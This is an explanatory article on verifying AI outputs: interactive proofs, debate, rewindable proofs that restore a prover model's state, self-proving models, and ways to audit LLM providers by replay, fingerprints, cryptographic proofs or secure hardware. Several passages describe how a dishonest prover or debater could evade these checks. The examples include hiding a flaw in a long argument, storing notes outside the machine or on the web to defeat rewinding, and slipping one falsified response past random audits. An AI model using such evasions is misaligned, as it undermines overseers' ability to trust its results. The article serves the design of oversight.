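The prover first adds up over y alone and sends g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which simplifies to x + 1. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1 for x, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3. It then picks a random value for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 6 for this value, so the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 5 − 4y. The verifier gets 5 at y = 0 and 1 at y = 1, and confirms that they add up to 6. It then picks a random value for y, say 7, where the formula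 gives −23. The verifier computes g(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23 itself and accepts.

A prover that claims a total of 4 cannot send x + 1, because 1 and 2 do not add up to 4, so it has to send the formula of a different straight line. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the verifier picks that point, the prover must defend another false claim with one variable fewer. The last false claim is about a single value of g, which the verifier calculates itself. If the formula has 30 variables and is a straight line in each, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 30/p. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, that is about 1 in 77 quadrillion.

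The prover must send each formula before it learns the next random number. If it knew the verifier would pick 5, it could send a false line that crosses the true one at 5.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built a much more general protocol from sumchecks. It treats a computation as a circuit made of simple operations, called gates, arranged in layers. Each round of sumchecks reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about the layer before it, until only the input remains to check. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) states that, apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier's work grows in proportion to n + D, where n is the length of the input and D is the number of layers. The total number of gates hardly affects the verifier's work, while anyone who repeats the computation must evaluate every gate.

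Computer scientists call such a proof doubly efficient because the honest prover's work also stays reasonable. In the best recent versions, the prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation. Thaler's protocol for matrix multiplication, which saved time from the first use, is one example.

### Questions that only an expert can answer

The last step of the sumcheck needed g(5, 7), although x and y were supposed to be 0 or 1. The verifier could calculate it because g is a formula. Suppose instead that the four possible pairs (x, y) number four questions for a legal expert, and that g(x, y) is the expert's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The expert can answer those four questions, but no question is numbered (5, 7).

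The expert is an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings the verifier cannot see. The classical results on interactive proofs require the whole computation to be written as formulas like g, so they fail when part of it is an oracle. A proof system that works with any oracle is said to relativize. Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK's AI Security Institute have argued that only results that relativize are relevant to AI safety.

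Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no technique can remove this difficulty for every computation. Suppose a computation uses the expert's answers to a million yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing any one answer changes the result, so a prover can falsify it with a single lie. A verifier that checks 1,000 answers at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding that lie.

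### Two provers who disagree

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, avoids this problem by adding a second prover. Suppose the two provers report different numbers of yeses. The verifier asks both for separate counts of the first and second half-million answers. Since their totals differ, their counts must differ for at least one half, and the verifier splits that half again. After 20 rounds the provers disagree about a single answer, and the verifier asks the expert that question.

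This works with any oracle, but only if one of the provers is truthful. If both give the same false total, the verifier has no disagreement to investigate. If they give different false totals, the expert's answer may refute one and leave the verifier believing the other. Chen and colleagues add that the two models must be equally capable and have the right incentives. Irving, Christiano and Amodei linked the truthfulness assumption to the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

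*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports a reason to doubt this from trials of debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, and a judge who sees only a few steps of each argument has trouble telling the correct one from the flawed one.

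Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a very large number that is known to be composite but that nobody can factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one could use that ability to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, but they thought less obvious arguments of the same kind could, because a debater can build one by repeatedly choosing a sub-claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) reports that later work answers the objection with a modified protocol, prover-estimator debate.

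Barnes and Christiano also noted that an overseer could trust a long argument only if it is either short enough for a random search to find a single flaw or robust enough to fail only when it contains many flaws.

### Results that survive a few wrong answers

In July 2026, Chen, Kalai and Xi built a single-prover protocol that relies on this kind of robustness. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers cannot change its result. A prover can then get a false result accepted only by falsifying more than that fraction of the answers, and random checks will probably find a falsified answer.

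The prover supplies all the answers it claims to have received. With those answers filled in, the computation no longer contains an oracle, so an ordinary interactive proof can show that they lead to the claimed result. The verifier then puts t of the questions, chosen at random, to the real oracle. If the result is false, the chance that all t answers match is at most

(1 − ε)ᵗ

With ε = 1%, a false result goes undetected at most 13.4% of the time with 200 questions, and less than once in 23,000 times with 1,000 questions. These rates are the same whether the whole computation involves ten thousand questions or ten million.

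The verifier also has to confirm that each sampled question is the one the computation would have asked. Otherwise the prover could record a true answer to an irrelevant question. Confirming this is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, as they often would in a legal review. Chen and colleagues handle it by tracing the questions back level by level, with checksums that limit how far the prover can change its recorded answers along the way.

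This protocol is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, and its verifier makes few oracle queries. However, the verifier's computing time still grows with the number of questions in the whole computation. Another version avoids this growth by having the prover commit to its answers with a cryptographic hash, but it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that needs no robustness and only one oracle query if a low-degree polynomial can represent the oracle. The verifier compares the polynomials at a random point, as in the sumcheck protocol. Such a polynomial exists for any database, but the verifier must query it at points between the real entries, and a human expert cannot answer those queries.

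Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is reasonable to expect, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers does not mean much. They suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority.

That argument works for questions such as whether most of a company's contracts are fair, but not for whether any of 10,000 clauses is illegal, because one changed answer can reverse the result. Having five people judge each clause does not help the verifier. The prover then has to falsify three answers out of 50,000 instead of one out of 10,000, and this smaller fraction is harder to find by sampling. Such spot checks are therefore a poor way to look for a single forbidden action in a long trajectory, which is often what overseers care about most.

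The verifier also needs a description of the computation, such as a list of what to ask the expert and how to combine the answers. Writing this description is part of the work of specification. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks that nobody knows how to break down this way.

### Restoring the prover before every question

Spot checks work only if the prover fixes its answers before it knows which ones the verifier will check. In October 2026, Guan, Kalai, Rothblum and Xi found a way to ensure this without cryptography or a second prover. If the prover is an AI model on a machine that the verifier controls, the verifier can save the model's state and restore it later. They call the result a rewindable interactive proof, and it goes as follows:

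1. The prover carries out the computation, consulting the oracle wherever necessary, and records the value of every gate and every oracle answer.
2. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code. The encoded string is longer, and the strings for any two different records differ in a large share of their positions. The verifier saves the prover's state at this point.
3. The verifier reads a few positions of the string and uses them in an interactive proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. This takes several rounds, in which the prover prepares further strings and the verifier saves its state again.
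4. The verifier picks t oracle questions at random. With the prover's help, it recovers each question and its recorded answer from the encoded string, and then puts the question to the oracle.
5. It accepts only if every check succeeds.

Without the encoding, a few dozen random checks would almost never find one false gate among a hundred million. In the encoded string, even a single changed gate affects many positions.

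The prover never sends the long strings, so it could try to make up the value at each position when the verifier asks for it. Suppose the verifier wants positions 12 and 40. A prover that remembered the question about position 12 could choose a value for position 40 that agreed with its earlier answer. The verifier prevents this by restoring the prover to the state saved before the first question, so the prover has no record of the question about position 12 when it is asked about position 40.

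The prover's answer to each question therefore depends only on the saved state and that question. The saved state has to include any random numbers the prover uses, or its answers could vary from one restoration to the next. In principle, the verifier could restore the state before asking about each position and record all the answers as one fixed string. The prover's chance of cheating successfully is thus no greater than if it had written that string out in advance.

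Barnes and Christiano had used a similar technique in their debates. They saved a copy of a debater whenever it made a statement, so that its opponent could later question the copy, which had no information about how the debate had continued.

A second prover that cannot communicate with the first could also hold it to fixed answers, but less efficiently than rewinding, which does not increase the error. In the standard conversion that Guan and colleagues give, an error of s with q questions becomes 1 − (1 − s)/q with two provers. If s is 1/3 and q is 64, the new error is about 99%, and the verifier would have to repeat the whole protocol 105 times to bring it back to 1/3.

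All of this fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier does not restore. For example, the prover could write "position 12" to an outside file, read it after the verifier restores the prover's state, and adjust its next answer. Guan and colleagues state that such external storage breaks soundness. The trusted base must therefore include the isolation of the prover's machine.

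Isolation is hard to achieve for an agent that normally uses a browser, a shared disk or other software tools. Even the oracle could serve as outside memory, because although the theorem assumes that the oracle's answers never depend on earlier queries, a prover with access to the live web might be able to post a note there and read it later. A customer who uses a model through a company's servers cannot be sure that the company restores everything, so the method suits developers and others who control the machine.

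### Where the verifier breaks even

Guan and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, to measure how much work was required. Their oracle was a small image classifier that takes a candidate digit and a view containing only six of an image's non-zero pixels, and outputs whether it would predict that digit. It identified the right digit in 59.4% of random views. The computation ran the classifier on many views of the same image and reported whether it predicted the candidate for more than half of them.

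If 81% of the views favour the correct digit, the computation's robustness is 0.31, because someone would have to change 31% of the answers to remove that digit's majority. Giving a wrong digit a majority would take at least as many changes, since each view favours only one digit and so at most 19% favour any wrong one. The median robustness in the experiment was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size.

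Guan and colleagues chose the number of sampled answers so that

(1 − ε)ᵗ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹, which gives t ≥ 41 ln 2 / −ln(1 − ε)

The numerator is 28.42. With ε = 0.3125, the denominator is 0.3747 and t must be at least 75.8, so the verifier needs 76 queries. It would need 80 at ε = 0.30 and 74 at ε = 0.32, which matches the reported range. With the other possible errors included, the verifier would accept a false result less than once in a trillion runs.

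| Views in the computation | Verifier's oracle queries | Time to evaluate directly | Verifier's time, as a multiple | Prover's time, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (2⁸) | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 (2¹⁶) | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46.2 | 117 |
| 1.05 million (2²⁰) | 76 | 238 µs | 3.97 | 64.8 |
| 4.2 million (2²²) | 76 | 953 µs | 1.17 | 60.9 |
| 16.8 million (2²⁴) | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39 | 59.2 |
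| 67.1 million (2²⁶) | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 | 58.8 |

The verifier is still slightly slower than direct evaluation at 2²² views but much faster at 2²⁴. Guan and colleagues put the break-even point at about seven million views. At the largest size, the verifier saves 13.7 milliseconds, but the prover spends about 0.9 seconds to achieve this. The total cost is lower only if the prover's computing time is at least 67 times cheaper than the verifier's.

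These times also exclude saving and restoring the prover's state. The verifier reads 64 columns of the encoded record, and restoring the prover for each column would take 64 milliseconds in total, even at one millisecond per restore. That is more than four times as long as the verifier saves at the largest size. Copying a large language model's state would probably take more than a millisecond.

This task does not need a prover. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could estimate the majority itself by running the classifier on about as many random views. They also selected 50 images for which the smallest version of the computation had a robustness of at least 1/8, meaning that the classifier gave the right digit on at least about 62.5% of the views. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how much work the protocol takes, but weak evidence that useful tasks are robust enough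 for it. A computation in which each answer determines the next question would be a better test, because sampling alone could not replace the prover there.

### When every answer costs money

The break-even point is so high partly because Guan and colleagues computed all the classifier's answers in advance, so both direct evaluation and the protocol only had to look them up. Direct evaluation took only about 0.23 nanoseconds per view. Oracle queries would normally take much longer. If each took one microsecond, the verifier would break even at roughly 550 views instead of seven million.

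Suppose each query is a call to a language model that costs one cent. The verifier's 76 queries cost 76 cents, and its own computing costs almost nothing. Direct evaluation costs $2.56 with 256 views. With 67 million views it costs about $671,000, while the verifier pays 80 cents. Verification is cheaper once direct evaluation needs more than about 76 queries. If a human expert answers the queries for $20 each, the break-even point stays the same, but the verifier's 76 queries cost $1,520.

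The honest prover, however, makes every query in the computation, which costs $671,000 in model calls for 67 million views. A company that pays for both the prover and the verifier therefore pays the full cost of direct evaluation plus the verifier's 80 cents. It would spend less by running the computation itself on a trusted machine.

The overseer saves money if someone else pays for the prover's queries. The total cost can also fall if the prover can work out the answers more cheaply, for example if it is a model that has learned to predict what a legal expert would say. This is probably the most interesting case for AI oversight, because such a model is meant to save the expert's time.

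The verifier rejects if even one sampled answer differs from the oracle's, so a prover that predicts the expert imperfectly can fail. A prover that predicts 99% of the answers correctly would pass 76 checks only 47% of the time, even though its result would still be right because the computation is robust. With 99.9% accuracy, it would pass 93% of the time. The verifier may also reject a perfect prover if the expert sometimes answers the same question differently.

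A more lenient rule could fix this. If the verifier sampled 121 answers and allowed up to five mismatches, it would accept the 99% accurate prover more than 99% of the time. For ε = 0.3125, it would still accept a false result at this stage with probability below 2⁻⁴¹. The rule would require 45 more expert answers, which is few compared with having the expert answer everything. Guan and colleagues did not test such a rule.

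### Rewinding compared with a cryptographic proof

When the verifier does not control the prover's machine, the usual alternative is a SNARG, a short cryptographic proof that a computation gave a stated result. Guan and colleagues compared the two methods using Flock, a fast SNARG system for checking many evaluations of a hash function called BLAKE3. They kept Flock's underlying proof but replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. The test computation has no oracle because ordinary SNARGs cannot handle one.

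Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest computation. Part of the gain came from not hashing its proof strings and not finishing the encoding of parts that the verifier never read. Their protocol also needs only 40 bits of security, because a rewindable prover gets one attempt per run, in front of the verifier, whereas Flock uses a 128-bit setting because someone forging a SNARG can retry in private as often as they like.

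Rewindable proofs are faster but give a narrower guarantee. Anyone can check a SNARG later, while the record of a rewindable proof is weak evidence to outsiders unless they trust the verifier to have restored the prover each time. However, rewinding does not rest on cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues question whether overseers should depend on such assumptions now that AI is bringing them under closer scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that if correct would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, and give a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

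### Models trained to prove their answers

Someone still has to build a prover that can follow the protocol. In the MNIST experiment, the prover was an ordinary program. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead train a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is correct. They call this a self-proving model.

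Amit and colleagues start from the problem that high average accuracy doesn't guarantee any particular answer. If a model that scores 90% on algebra questions answers "42" to one of them, the score doesn't show whether that answer is among the 10% it gets wrong. The verifier's soundness holds for every question and every prover, so the probability that it accepts a wrong answer is never more than the soundness error, s. Models can differ in how often they convince the verifier. They define a model's Verifiability, β, as the probability that it answers a randomly drawn question and the verifier accepts. The model must then be correct at least β − s of the time.

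Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate recorded conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. Producing these recordings is straightforward if an efficient honest prover exists. Sometimes it is easier to choose the proof first and construct a question to fit it. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own conversations and learns from those that the verifier accepts. If the verifier never accepts one, the model has nothing to learn from, so they suggest starting with transcript learning.

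Their experiment used greatest common divisors. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 78 and 66, a prover can supply the numbers −5 and 6. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 78 and 66, and that

−5 × 78 + 6 × 66 = 6

Any number that divides both 78 and 66 must also divide the left side, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The best training method reached 96% Verifiability, according to Papernotes' summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. In the other 4% of cases, the user gets no verified answer but knows not to rely on the model's output.

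A computer can find greatest common divisors quickly, so this proof saves no work. A proof can save work only if the task's answers are hard to find but easy to check. The task also needs a precisely defined correct answer and a verifier shown to be sound, and the company's legal records provide neither.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, address such tasks by training the verifier too. In their example, a powerful model writes code to match a description in ordinary language that nobody can turn into a formal specification. A weaker, trusted model learns from labelled examples how to question the powerful one and decide whether the code matches the description.

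*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) found that verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive, while those trained with provers that argued for a given answer regardless of its truth learned to check what they received. The prover in that game sends a single message, and Hammond and Adam-Day proved that the best strategies in such a game need not form a valid proof system. They proposed protocols with several rounds of questions, some with a second prover, and tested them on code validation and on a toy problem about whether two networks have the same structure.

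Hammond and Adam-Day review other experiments from 2024, which gave mixed results. In one, debate between two models helped a weaker judge more than advice from a single model did, but the judge did only slightly better than it did alone. In another, training made a helpful prover more accurate and its verifier harder to fool.

No theorem guarantees that a trained verifier is sound against every possible prover. Its soundness is estimated from the attacks people have tried, so it needs the same kind of testing as the agent it checks. If a verifier withstands 3,000 independent attacks, the zero-failure bound supports an error rate below 0.1% for attacks drawn in the same way, but a stronger prover may find other attacks. Human verifiers have a similar weakness because classical soundness assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*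 (2026) points out. In Guan and colleagues' protocol, the expert answers only 76 separate questions, and a program does the rest of the checking.

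## Proving or repeating a language model's computation

Rewinding suits a verifier who controls the prover's machine, but most people use a language model through a provider whose machines they cannot inspect. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without the customer noticing, such as answering with a smaller model than the one requested at busy times, storing the weights less precisely or cutting the reasoning budget. Mistakes can also change a model's output without the customer knowing why. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug that kept Anthropic's servers from choosing the most likely tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The bug went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

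Tests of one model are little use to an overseer if the provider then serves another, so the overseer may first need to check whether the provider ran the stated model on the stated input. An auditor can check this by repeating the computation, or two parties can each run it and have a referee settle any disagreement. Alternatively, the provider can supply a cryptographic proof, or secure hardware can sign a record of the program it ran.

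Timings from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, let us price most of these on one scale. The main test model was Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32.5 billion weights, all public. Each of the shorter runs covered 4,096 tokens, of which the model generated the last 16. An ordinary serving program completes such a run in about 1.06 seconds on a graphics processor that rents for $2.50 an hour, so the run costs 0.07 cents.

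### Rescoring a recorded reply

A model generates its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. An auditor with a recorded reply already has all the tokens, so it can feed in the prompt and reply together and get the model's predictions for every position in one parallel pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of such a pass at three to five times that of generation. In Solberg's tests, a pass over 4,096 tokens took 0.46 seconds and cost 0.03 cents.

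The saving depends on how many requests the provider's servers handle at once. If the model had generated 512 of those tokens for a single customer, at the 25 tokens per second Solberg measured, generation would have taken about 20 seconds and rescoring would still have taken only 0.46 seconds. A server that handles 32 requests at once uses its processor much more efficiently, and rescoring then takes about a third as much processor time as generating the reply.

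The auditor can't expect exactly the same numbers, though, because computers round after each floating-point operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In arithmetic with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends on its type, its software and how many other requests it is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token is then computed from a different text. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model that always picked the most likely token gave 80 different replies to 1,000 copies of the same prompt.

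Special software can fix the order of operations, so that a rerun on the same kind of hardware matches exactly. Providers often mix hardware and software, however, so Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that tolerates rounding. It relies on how serving programs pick a token at random. The program gives each candidate a score,

score = model's raw score + temperature × noise

and picks the highest. The noise comes from a random seed. If the auditor knows the seed, it can reproduce the noise exactly, and only the model's raw scores can differ.

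Suppose the auditor's scores are 5.30 for "blue" and 5.25 for "grey", but the provider's reply has "grey". A gap of 0.05 is small enough to come from rounding, while a gap of 3 would suggest a different model or an altered reply. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that from honest runs on trusted hardware. One mismatch doesn't cause later ones, because the auditor scores each position using the provider's own preceding tokens.

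More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With 300 tokens, a random sample from a model with weights cut to 4 bits scored worse than a random honest one over 99.9% of the time. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from different hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test did not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 if honest providers might use either Nvidia A100 or H200 processors. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, found a 5.8-fold spread in reproducibility across nine models from seven providers, so a single tolerance will not work for all of them.

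Averaging the gaps works well for finding changes that affect the whole reply, but much less well for finding a single altered token. The test caps each gap, so one altered token in 300 can raise the average by at most 1/300 of the cap. An auditor worried about one changed word in a command would also have to look at the largest gaps, and would sometimes raise a false alarm because of rounding.

Other methods have the provider send a fingerprint of the model's internal values along with its reply. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that its fingerprints need less than a thousandth of the storage of the full values, and that they detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that *TOPLOC*'s single threshold did not work for small deviations such as quantization, which stores numbers less precisely. Their own fingerprint detected 4-bit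 weights from two tokens. But a fingerprint doesn't show that the model wrote the reply, because a provider could write any text itself, run the correct model over it and send a valid fingerprint.

### Settling a dispute between two runs

All of these checks require an auditor who can run the whole model. In refereed delegation, the referee needs to run only a small part of it. Two parties run the same computation and save a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of their results after every layer. If their answers differ, the referee searches for the first layer where their hashes differ, much as the verifier in a debate narrows a disagreement between two counts to a single answer.

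Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, so six hash comparisons are enough to find one layer whose input both parties accept and whose output they dispute. The referee then reruns that layer, which would take about 7 milliseconds for 4,096 tokens if each layer takes an equal share of the 0.46 seconds.

The referee does little computation, but every response now needs a second run, which costs about 0.07 cents, or 0.03 cents if the second party only rescores the recorded reply. Song notes that Verde, a system of this kind, needs at least one honest party, as debate does. The computation also has to be deterministic, because otherwise two honest parties would disagree over a rounding difference in the first layer.

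### From a computation to equations

A cryptographic proof removes the need for an honest second party. The prover writes every step of the computation into a table and shows that the entries satisfy certain equations. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, illustrates this with powers. To compute 2², start from 2⁰ = 1 and multiply by 2 twice:

| Base | Exponent | Result | Previous row |
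|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | first |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | second |

Each row must either be a starting row, with exponent 0 and result 1, or follow from the row it names. Gabbay turns such rules into arithmetic in which zero means true. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. With base a, exponent b, result c, and primes for the previous row, the rule is

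(b² + (c − 1)²) × ((a − a′)² + (b − b′ − 1)² + (c − a·c′)²) = 0

In the last row, the left factor is 4 + 9 = 13 and the right factor is 0, so the rule holds. If the prover claims that 2² = 5, the factors are 20 and 1, and their product is no longer zero.

The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier confirm, without reading the table, that this expression adds up to zero over all the rows. A zero total doesn't guarantee that every row is correct, because proof systems work with remainders modulo a prime, where nonzero squares can add up to zero. Modulo 5, for example, 1² + 2² = 0. Practical systems therefore multiply each row's expression by its own random weight before adding, so that a false row almost certainly makes the total nonzero.

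A language model needs many more kinds of step than multiplication. Solberg replaces its floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. To prove that 37/8 rounds to 5, for instance, a prover can supply a quotient q and remainder r with

8q + r = 37 + 4, where r is between 0 and 7

The only solution in whole numbers is q = 5 and r = 1. Modulo 17, though, q = 3 and r = 0 also pass, because they give 24, which differs from 41 by 17. A dishonest prover could use such wrap-arounds to change the model's output. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and limits on each equation's entries keep both sides too small to wrap around.

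For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input and output appear together in a fixed table. A proof covering 4,096 tokens needs 108 billion of these lookups. The check adds one fraction for each looked-up value, modulo the prime p, so p copies of the same false value add up to zero and go unnoticed. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into 103 groups, each too small for this to happen.

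The prover makes the proof a single message by committing to the table with hashes, then hashing everything it has sent so far to generate the verifier's random challenges. A SNARG, the kind of proof that Guan and colleagues compared with rewinding, uses this method to avoid needing a live verifier. A cheating prover can retry in private, but each attempt succeeds with probability about 2⁻¹⁰³, so the chance that any of 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds is below one in 500 billion.

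### Ninety seconds for four thousand tokens

Solberg's system, Sable, ran on one graphics processor and checked its proofs on one ordinary processor core:

| Model | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | 6.4 cents |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | 28 cents |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 165.1 MiB | 26.5 s | 8.5 cents |
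| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s | 5.9 cents |

For Qwen2.5-32B and 4,096 tokens, proving takes about 50 times as long as running the whole-number model and about 90 times as long as ordinary 8-bit inference. The last model in the table uses about a tenth of its weights for each token, but its proof takes nearly as long, partly because the prover has to commit to all its weights.

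In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a reply (*Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). Its overhead is similar, at 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). According to Solberg, FlashProve took 223 seconds on one H100 processor to prove 24 inputs of 1,024 tokens each for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them per token. Each proof is about 18.8 MB and, unlike Sable's, keeps the weights secret.

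By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely next one. It does not cover random sampling or show whether the provider cut the reply short. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the rule for when to stop, and sampling from a seed that depends on a random number the customer chooses. The customer must also see the whole input, including any instructions the provider added, because otherwise the proof is for a different prompt from the one the customer knows.

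Progress has been fast. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM, an earlier system, although part of the gain comes from newer hardware and from giving up secrecy. By Solberg's account, zkLLM's 803-second proof covered 2,048 tokens. A prover can process a finished reply in one parallel pass, as an auditor can. *TOPLOC* multiplied the 803 seconds by 2,000, as if each token needed its own proof, and estimated that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply. Karvonen and colleagues repeated that estimate in 2025.

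noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes early results from Attestable, a start-up that reports proving 53 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B on one H100. Sable's rate for its 4,096-token proof is 44 per second, so several groups have now arrived at roughly the same speed.

The provider also has to serve the version of the model that it can prove. On Wikipedia text, Solberg's whole-number model and the original had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher, while an ordinary 8-bit version raised perplexity by only 0.7%. The losses on exam-style tasks were smaller. Qwen2.5-32B's score fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and from 88.6% to 88.0% on school mathematics problems.

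These whole-number models would also simplify replay and disputes, because anyone with the weights can recompute the reply bit for bit, without allowing for rounding differences. On Solberg's serving program, a pass over 4,096 tokens takes about 1.3 seconds and costs about 0.09 cents. A provider willing to accept the loss of accuracy could therefore offer exact replay at about a seventieth of the price of a proof.

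### Checking only part of the computation

Some recent systems try to save work by proving only a random sample of steps. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the values inside the model, then reveals only those along a path through it and the weights involved. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, and the verifier checks 3.4 MB of data in 12.44 milliseconds. By comparison, zkLLM's full proof for Llama-2-7B took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check, but was only 183 kB. The lighter method can miss a falsification confined to a few values, because those values may lie off the path.

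Song samples steps inside a cryptographic proof, so the weights stay secret and the provider can keep using ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Each sampled step must match the correct result within a tolerance for rounding. By default, the proof checks 315 samples. A provider that replaced just under half of the tokens in every reply would still pass every time, because Song's guarantee applies only above that threshold. Lowering the threshold to a tenth of the tokens requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

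Song argues that the ways a provider is likely to save money affect most of the computation, so a loose threshold still catches them. This seems right for a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, but much less so for an attacker who changes a few words. Even with sampling, the prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

### A signature from the chip

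Another approach uses secure hardware called a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that outside programs cannot read or alter. When it loads a program, the hardware computes a hash of the code and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing an attestation. A customer who knows the hash of the right program can check the attestation in a fraction of a second, without the model's weights.

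The model runs at close to normal speed, so this may be the cheapest way to cover every response. Assuming protection slowed inference by 10%, it would add about 0.007 cents to the 0.07-cent cost in Solberg's example.

In exchange, the verifier must also trust the chip, its internal software and the manufacturer's keys. Song points out that attestation also depends on the chip resisting side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. The provider that customers want to check usually owns the building and the machines, so it has physical access to the chips. According to noze, attestation on Nvidia's H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. It therefore protects much better against a dishonest employee with remote access than against a determined company or government with physical access to the chip.

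### The bill for a million responses

The table gives the added cost of each method for a provider that sends a million responses like the one in Solberg's test. It leaves out the cost of storage, data transfer, and checking proofs and signatures.

| Method | Added cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a random 1% | $3.20 | The provider cannot predict which responses |
| Replay every response | $320 | The auditor has the weights and the prompts |
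| Second run for refereed disputes | $740 | One of the two parties is honest |
| Secure hardware, if 10% slower | $74 | The chip and its maker are trustworthy |
| Prove every response | $64,000 | The cryptography is sound |

An auditor who replays 1% of responses at random has a 99% chance of missing any particular falsified one. If the provider falsifies 300, the chance of missing them all is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

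so the audit catches the provider with probability of about 95%. This costs about one twenty-thousandth as much as proving every response. The calculation is the zero-failure bound again, which Zhou also applies to replay checks.

The 95% figure assumes that the provider commits to its responses before it learns which ones the auditor will replay, as with the spot checks in an interactive proof. It also assumes that replay detects every falsified response that is replayed. If replay detects only half of them, the provider can falsify 600 responses with the same 95% chance of being caught.

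A cheat who used a substitute model for 300 responses out of a million would save only about 22 cents, even if the substitute cost nothing to run. But someone who needs to falsify only one response, such as an instruction to transfer money, has a 99% chance of getting past the audit.

### When a proof is worth six cents

Proofs are most useful when nobody outside the provider is allowed to see the weights or the prompts. A customer cannot replay a closed model, and the provider may not want to give an auditor a copy. FlashProve is designed for this case, but Sable is not. Sable encodes each block of weights as about 4.2 million pieces, and each proof reveals 153 randomly chosen pieces of every block. Any half of the pieces are enough to reconstruct a block, so a customer who kept about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the entire model.

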